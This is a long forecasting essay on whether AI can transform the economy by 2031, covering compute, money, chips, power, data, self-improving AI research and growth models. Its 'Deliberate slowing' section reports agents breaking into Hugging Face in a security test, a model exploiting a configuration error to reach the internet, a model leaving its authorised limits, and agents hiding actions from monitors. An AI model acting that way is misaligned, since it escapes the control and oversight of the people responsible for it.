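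Training (both pre-training on text and reinforcement learning) also competes for chips with experiments and with inference, which means running the finished model for customers. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's electricity. A company whose sales are growing needs more chips for inference, so it has to buy chips faster or leave fewer of them for its next model.

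### Carrying the trend to 2030

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but their developers haven't said. Five years of fivefold growth from Grok 4 gives

5 × 10²⁶ × 5⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

for the largest run in 2030. Fourfold growth would give about 5 × 10²⁹, and sixfold growth about 4 × 10³⁰.

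Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Of the four limits it considered, it expected electricity to constrain training first and chips second. Its chip estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading AI chip at the time) that would provide the same computing power.

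| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

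Latency limits training because its steps must run in sequence, and each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 2030 training run would be almost eight times as large as the one Epoch AI considers feasible. It would be possible only if the electricity supply were near the top of the estimated range. Another year of fivefold growth would bring the 2031 run to about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is more than the most optimistic estimates for power and chips allow.

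An eightfold shortfall amounts to only about seven months of progress if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Even if methods didn't improve at all, it would amount to only 15 months of growth in physical compute. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would still require growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than capacity at the largest data centres. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Developers have made up much of the difference by training for longer. The largest runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, which combines with the growth in capacity to give about 4.6-fold a year. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better methods arrive before they finish.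 Epoch AI expects developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, they would have to build faster or link more sites to keep up the fivefold growth.

Epoch AI is no more pessimistic than it was in 2024. Its *AI in 2030* argues that compute, investment, data and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training runs that year will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 2024 report estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 gigawatts, so at the same efficiency the newer range would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Continuing the fivefold trend would take around 47 gigawatts.

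### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that they expect to spend close to $750 billion for the full year. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and have negative cash flow of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

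The spending figures fit the growth in chip sales quite well. Quarterly spending rose 1.8-fold in a year, and *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, puts the yearly improvement in hardware at 1.4-fold. Multiplied, these give about 2.5-fold yearly growth, the same rate Epoch AI (2026) finds for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

If hardware keeps improving at the same rate, the four companies would have to spend about $7.6 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US GDP, to keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year. It is hard to see where that money would come from unless AI had already made the economy much larger, so growth in total computing power will probably slow before 2031.

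A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100 per cent in about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that speeding up chip production would require "dramatic economic changes", because capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

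Investors have started to resist the spending. Business Standard reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, down from $24.5 billion a year earlier. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion. The ratings agency Moody's had already warned in July that the spending could "threaten credit quality", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

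Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), however, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But the analysis was published in August, before the fall in share prices, and it leaves open whether financing could become an obstacle later. The big technology companies are still very profitable, and Google says it can't meet the demand for its data centres. They can probably pay for growth in 2027, but three more years at the same rate are much more doubtful.

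### Chips and memory

Computing power sold in new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. By contrast, the combined computing power of Google's own chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

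Memory is scarcer than processors. A chip that runs a large model needs fast memory for the model's parameters and for the text the model is processing, and long agent tasks involve a lot of text. Samsung said in April that the gap between supply and demand for AI memory would widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Samsung benefits from the shortage, but its record 72 per cent margin suggests that buyers are competing for scarce memory.

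The shortage may affect the use of AI more than its training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive to use and that everyday users will move to smaller ones. Even so, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. The upper figure is about the size of the American labour force. If those copies could do ordinary jobs unaided, the memory supply would not stop them from having a large effect by 2031.

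### Electricity

Data-centre construction has so far kept up with the growth in training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days on 16,000 H100s, so each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Epoch AI now puts the largest data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same rate per chip, that data centre could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the training compute expected at the end of 2026 if it grows fivefold a year from Grok 4.

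The United States as a whole has plenty of electricity for a single training run. A run that draws 6 gigawatts would use half a per cent of the country's generating capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts. The difficulty is getting that much power to one place. Aluminium smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, draw around 1 gigawatt each. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania, two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of grid costs and sought to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts.

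Companies can build their own gas or solar plants, or divide a training run between regions. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, which is expensive but not prohibitive. Time is a harder constraint, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and a rapid expansion of the power supply takes three to five. A company that decides in 2028 that it needs new power stations won't have them before 2031.

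### Human-written data

Larger models need more text. Training typically uses compute most efficiently with around 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, and the run on the fivefold trend would need about 2.3 quadrillion. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, according to Epoch AI's 2024 report. That is very roughly 650 trillion tokens, and much of the text is repetitive or badly written.

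Developers can train on good text several times, though the model learns less from each repetition. Epoch AI thought images, video and sound might triple the supply of training data. Developers can also have models write training material for other models, or use reinforcement learning, which relies on problems to solve rather than more text. Both methods work best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human text would slow progress least in mathematics and programming.

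*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, predicts that natural text will run out at about the time growth in training compute slows. It also suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model gained in pre-training. If that is right and models still fall short of the crucial thresholds by about 2030, the next comparable advance could take decades. The five-year claim would then depend on the models of the next three years reaching those thresholds.

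### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that adding chips will soon bring smaller gains, even if companies can afford them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score on a mathematics exam rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, its score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

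Such poor returns mattered little at first, because reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of 9 per cent. Once both use 100 units, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

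Letting models compute for longer still improves their results, but the customer pays for the extra computation with each use. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord predicted that the "tail-wind" from scaling would roughly halve and that there would be "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also expected a bit of slowing during 2026, which test scores don't show, but it is too early to test his main prediction.

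Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, but notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. A job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

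Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and another study found that a better method of reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain from extra compute. The cost trend also has weaknesses, since small models trained to imitate large ones do particularly well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Falling prices address Ord's worry about whether people will be able to afford today's abilities, but not his worry about where new abilities will come from. If compute's contribution halved, capability would rise about a quarter more slowly on Ho and colleagues' central estimates. The time horizon would double about every five months, and AI would manage year-long software tasks at 80 per cent success in about spring 2030, a year later than at the four-month rate. The price would then take another year or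 two to fall, leaving very little of the five years for the economy to respond.

### Deliberate slowing

Developers may also choose to slow down. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much compute as the models it watches. If compute grows fivefold a year, this extra demand amounts to a one-time delay of about six weeks in compute growth.

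OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This much broader pause covered training and most internal use of its most capable models, but lasted only 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic's narrower pause stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

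In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The call has not produced an obvious slowdown. By 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

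The two OpenAI pauses lasted less than a month in total, too short to affect a forecast for 2031. But the problem behind them may recur. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs. A worse incident could lead to a much longer halt, particularly if governments imposed it. A long halt would be difficult for one company alone, because its competitors could continue.

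A delay of one or two years would matter far more to a five-year forecast than to a twenty-year one. With a four-month doubling time, AI would be able to complete year-long software tasks with 80 per cent success in spring 2029, leaving more than two and a half years for the economy to change. A one-year delay would leave well under two years, and a two-year delay about eight months. With a seven-month doubling time, the date is August 2031, so either delay would push it past the end-of-2031 deadline.

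A halt might delay progress by less time than it lasted. Chip factories and power stations would presumably keep expanding while training stopped, so developers could resume with larger runs. If the halt applied only to training, firms could also spend the time learning to use the models they already had. A halt that also covered the use of capable models, as OpenAI's did internally in September, would delay the economic effects too.

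## Whether AI research will speed itself up

Generative AI already helps researchers build its successors, mainly by writing code. If that help became strong enough, each generation of AI would produce the next one faster, even without more chips or staff. A calculation from September 2026 suggests the effect is about 60 per cent as strong as this would require. But the effect is growing, and other plausible inputs to the same calculation would put it at the threshold already.

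### Why short forecasts rely on the loop

The computer scientist I. J. Good described this idea in 1964. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his claim that the first machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine would design a better one.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. It states that many leading researchers expect AI to have a bigger impact than all previous technological revolutions because they think it will automate AI research.

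AI research is a good candidate for early automation because most of it happens on computers and much of it produces results that a program can score. The companies that build the models would also use the AI researcher themselves, so they wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt it. People who expect transformative AI by 2031 also have to explain how so much progress could happen in five years, particularly if they trust the longest of METR's doubling times.

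Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most quoted forecast of this kind. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he put the chance of AI research happening with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. He called this a "reluctant view". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also wrote in 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities.

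But automating AI research doesn't necessarily accelerate it. If AI replaced every researcher at a company and did exactly as much work as they had done, progress would continue at the same speed. For AI research to keep speeding itself up, better AI has to increase the amount of useful research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a company whose chips can run one AI researcher. That researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the company's software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers.

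If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers writing one paper a month each need three months. If the third then takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month, so progress speeds up.

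The usual measure of this is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In symbols, software efficiency is proportional to

(cumulative research effort)^r

so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI supplies all the research, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime. Dividing by two gives the time that each doubling takes, relative to the last:

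2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 every doubling takes the same amount of time. At r = 1.2 each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 each takes about 19 per cent more. The table uses an assumed time of one month for the first doubling after full automation.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 9.9 months | 44 months |
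| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | 7.3 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 3.0 | 37 per cent shorter | 2.4 months | 1 week |

For any r above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about nine months at r = 1.2). That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches it. Forethought argues that the limit is probably well above the level of the first fully automated AI researchers, since nothing suggests that human intelligence is the most that chips could support. If so, a short explosion would still be possible.

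The model simplifies a lot. It assumes that AI does all of the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the useful work, although in practice they would sometimes duplicate one another's efforts. It also assumes that the past relationship between effort and results would hold for a completely different kind of workforce.

Much of the speed in the table comes from the assumed first month, which doesn't depend on r. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months. A company with enough chips to train a leading model could then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and before long perhaps millions. Forethought guesses that this many extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two, but admits that this is speculation.

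Full automation could therefore bring a large one-time jump in speed, even without further acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two effects mathematically. In its simplest model, raising the basic productivity of research speeds up progress but doesn't change whether self-improvement is self-sustaining.

Even in the slowest row of the table, software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which is about as much as effective compute now grows in a year. So if r were 0.7 and the supply of new chips stopped on the day AI took over the research, progress would continue at roughly today's pace for almost a year and then slow down.

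### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software in some field improved with how fast the field's research effort grew. Forethought gives Epoch AI's central estimates for several kinds of software:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
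| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these, the 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because the figures exclude new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. It then cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips for experiments each year, whereas its model assumes a fixed supply. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last; at 2, it would take about 29 per cent less time. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" depends as much on these adjustments as on the data.

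Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges included values below 1. They also think the underlying data are poor. Counting researchers is a rough measure of effort because it treats brilliant and mediocre researchers as equal. Worse, chips became more plentiful over the same years, which allowed more experiments. If those experiments produced some of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers, AI researchers with no additional chips would achieve less than the historical value of r suggests.

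### What could break the loop

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other training that never reached a product. If ten times as many AI researchers shared the same chips, each would have a tenth as much compute and might spend most of their time waiting.

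Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many tests of that size. They could also rely more on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This helps if researchers can recognise good ideas at small scale. But some of the best methods of recent years seem to give larger gains in larger models. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of ways to use those methods. Whitfill and another colleague tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

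Training time is another limit, since the largest models take months to train. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold improvement to put toward a better model. It would give up some capability in each generation to reach the next one sooner.

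Until AI can do every part of the research, the remaining human work also limits the speed of the whole. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

If AI makes 80 per cent of a project ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, because the other 20 per cent would take as long as before. Moving researchers to the tasks that are holding up the project helps, but there may not be enough researchers.

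The work left to humans will probably include deciding which questions to pursue, a skill researchers often call taste. A program can check within minutes whether a change makes code run faster, but researchers may not know whether a new neural network design is worth a hundred million dollars of compute until they spend the money.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". Progress could be very fast for a year and then stall. For example, if training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then cutting that one's compute to zero would only halve the total. Similarly, the low-level code that runs on a chip can at most double in speed if it already uses half of the chip's capacity.

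A METR experiment shows something similar on a small scale. METR let agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People who had contributed to the contest estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run, when they seemed to run out of easy ideas. The agents' results come from a single run on a single problem, and METR published them in July, so newer models may well keep making progress for longer.

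### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and researchers replaced the assumption that AI does all the work with an estimate of how much it contributes now. They call the loop self-sustaining if progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. In their model that happens when

r × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points gained from better software) > 1

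They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term, 6.5, comes from the historical relationship between compute and the index, and means that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

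To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Nobody had shown convincingly that the earlier model made engineers more productive. By April 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 per cent a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

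At 9 per cent a point, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by nearly half. But with r at 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it would take about 35 per cent longer than the last one if nothing else changed. Progress keeps its present speed because companies also keep adding people and chips.

The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give about 2 to 4 per cent a point. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Even a fourfold gain in engineers' work would not produce four times as much research, because experiments still need chips. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, roughly its share of model development costs in one estimate, the fourfold gain would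 raise total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

But the 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that vary widely. The rest of the calculation, including threefold growth in research effort, is the same throughout the table.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
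| 3-fold (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.6 | 9 per cent |
| 10-fold (a 2026 Epoch AI estimate) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

Sixfold improvement would put the 9 per cent estimate almost exactly at the threshold, and tenfold improvement would put it above. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower r again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

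The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models are probably worth more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is therefore decent evidence that no such acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028. They ask AI companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, which would narrow the range considerably.

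### What the AI companies report

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index. According to its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much people and Claude each contributed. A model that overrates AI's part in a project would inflate the index, and the error might grow as projects become harder to follow.

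Even if the figure is right, it measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress. Leading a hundred small repairs may matter less than one good decision about what to train next. If Claude did the 26 per cent it leads instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

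Anthropic's pace of progress is a rough check on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of that pace. The 1.9-fold acceleration in its internal capabilities index comes close. But more chips and more reinforcement learning could also have caused that acceleration, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed.

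Other figures from Anthropic have similar weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's report that the code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Since agents can easily produce more code than a job needs, this overstates the gain in useful work. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about how to proceed with AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. This is better evidence because it concerns judgement, though making a small choice within a project is much easier than choosing the project.

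OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Lermen (2026) notes that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had predicted one by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines the intern as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

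OpenAI's own data make the achievement look more modest. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while scores on public benchmarks were climbing steeply. If he is right, the models have been improving mainly at tasks that are tidier than research. But when models fail at a task because they lack one ability, a new model that has it can suddenly succeed, so a flat period isn't strong evidence about the next two years.

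According to CSET, some observers see the current use of AI in AI research as the early stages of the loop Good described. Others note that people still direct the process, and compare AI tools to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people much more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues fits the second view for now, but the rapid growth in AI's share of the work is the best reason to think the first could become right.

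### Whether agents can do a whole research project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports one of the few independent tests. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which would have been astonishing two years earlier. But the researchers who wrote the papers assessed the agents' work and rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

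Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they may also have preferred their own approach, and reviewers reject many papers written by people too. Still, the results fit other evidence that agents can now carry out much of the work in AI research but are considerably worse at producing something an expert thinks is worth publishing.

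OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't contradict this, because mathematicians had already stated the question precisely and Lean could check the answer. AI researchers usually have neither a question that precise nor software that can check their answer.

A paper published in September 2026 by more than 20 researchers takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Its authors include Pachocki and Clark as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The paper is notable mainly because people from rival companies and critics of those companies all signed it. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That date is close to what METR's trend gives at a four-month doubling time, and it is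 open to the same doubts about untidy work.

### What the loop could add by 2031

The loop matters most to the five-year claim if progress would otherwise be slow. Suppose that AI's help doubled the pace of progress from the start of 2028. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months, AI would then reach 80 per cent success on year-long software tasks in autumn 2029 instead of August 2031. The economy would have more than two years to respond before the five years end, instead of four months. With a four-month doubling time, the date would move from spring 2029 to about August 2028, which would help much less.

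A strong and lasting boost from AI would be enough to double the pace, even without a self-sustaining loop. By the formula for partial automation, AI could provide that boost by doing half of the research instantly or by making three quarters of it three times as fast. That looks possible by 2028 if AI's contribution keeps growing as it did in 2026. But any slowdown in the supply of new chips would offset part of the gain.

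Money can also strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second channel, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Individual AI companies already work this way, since better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. Ideas also spread between companies. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shared improvements could let the industry speed up its own progress even if no single company could do so alone, so a calculation based only on Anthropic may understate the loop's strength.

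A larger problem for the five-year claim is that the loop might speed up progress in only some abilities. AI that is excellent at making training cheaper could lead to AI that is ever better at programming and mathematics, the abilities the loop needs, but little better at running a hospital ward. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

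They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. Automated researchers trying only to improve benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Hassabis thinks continual learning is one of the breakthroughs AGI probably still needs. Such a discovery would strengthen the five-year claim more than several further doublings of efficiency, but nobody has a good way to estimate whether or when automated research would produce one.

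## How capable AI would change the economy, and how fast

AI could speed up economic growth by doing work that people do now and by helping to discover new ideas. Most economists who have estimated the effect expect it to be modest by 2030, even if AI becomes very capable, because some necessary work would still need people and firms take years to reorganise. In some economic models, growth could be fast enough to fulfil the five-year claim, but only if AI's share of all work rises from little more than 1 per cent in mid-2026 to a large part by about 2030.

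### Workers that firms could copy

Rich countries grow slowly partly because firms can build more machines but not more workers. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income and the owners of capital receive 40 per cent. In a standard model, doubling the machines and buildings while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 32 per cent (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), since each worker can use only so much equipment. Doubling the workforce as well would double output.

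AI that could replace people would remove this limit, because a firm could copy it onto as many chips as it could buy. The firm could then spend part of the extra output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output again. In the simplest version of such an economy,

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

If chips and robots produced output worth their own cost every year, an economy that invested a quarter of its output and lost 5 per cent of its capital a year to wear would grow by 20 per cent a year. If they took 3.5 years to do so, the ratio Anthropic uses for American capital as a whole, growth would be only about 2 per cent. Explosive growth therefore requires both the ability to copy workers and copies that are cheap compared with what they produce.

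Chips and robots would also take time to build. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that physical capital would become the main limit on growth once AI could do all the essential thinking. That limit matters a great deal over five years, because new power stations alone can take three to five years to build.

### Ideas that feed back into growth

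New ideas are the other possible source of fast growth, because everyone can use an idea, such as a better battery design, at once. Ideas get harder to find, as in AI research, but AI could offset this by raising output, which would pay for more research.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek that describes models in which AI automates both production and research, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have collected the arguments for such "explosive growth", give it roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. This forecast is bold by the standards of economics, but it allows about 70 years longer than the five-year claim.

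Anthropic's economists find that ideas would add very little by 2030. In their model, permanently doubling research raises the stock of ideas by about 27 per cent, but this takes decades. In their most extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent higher.

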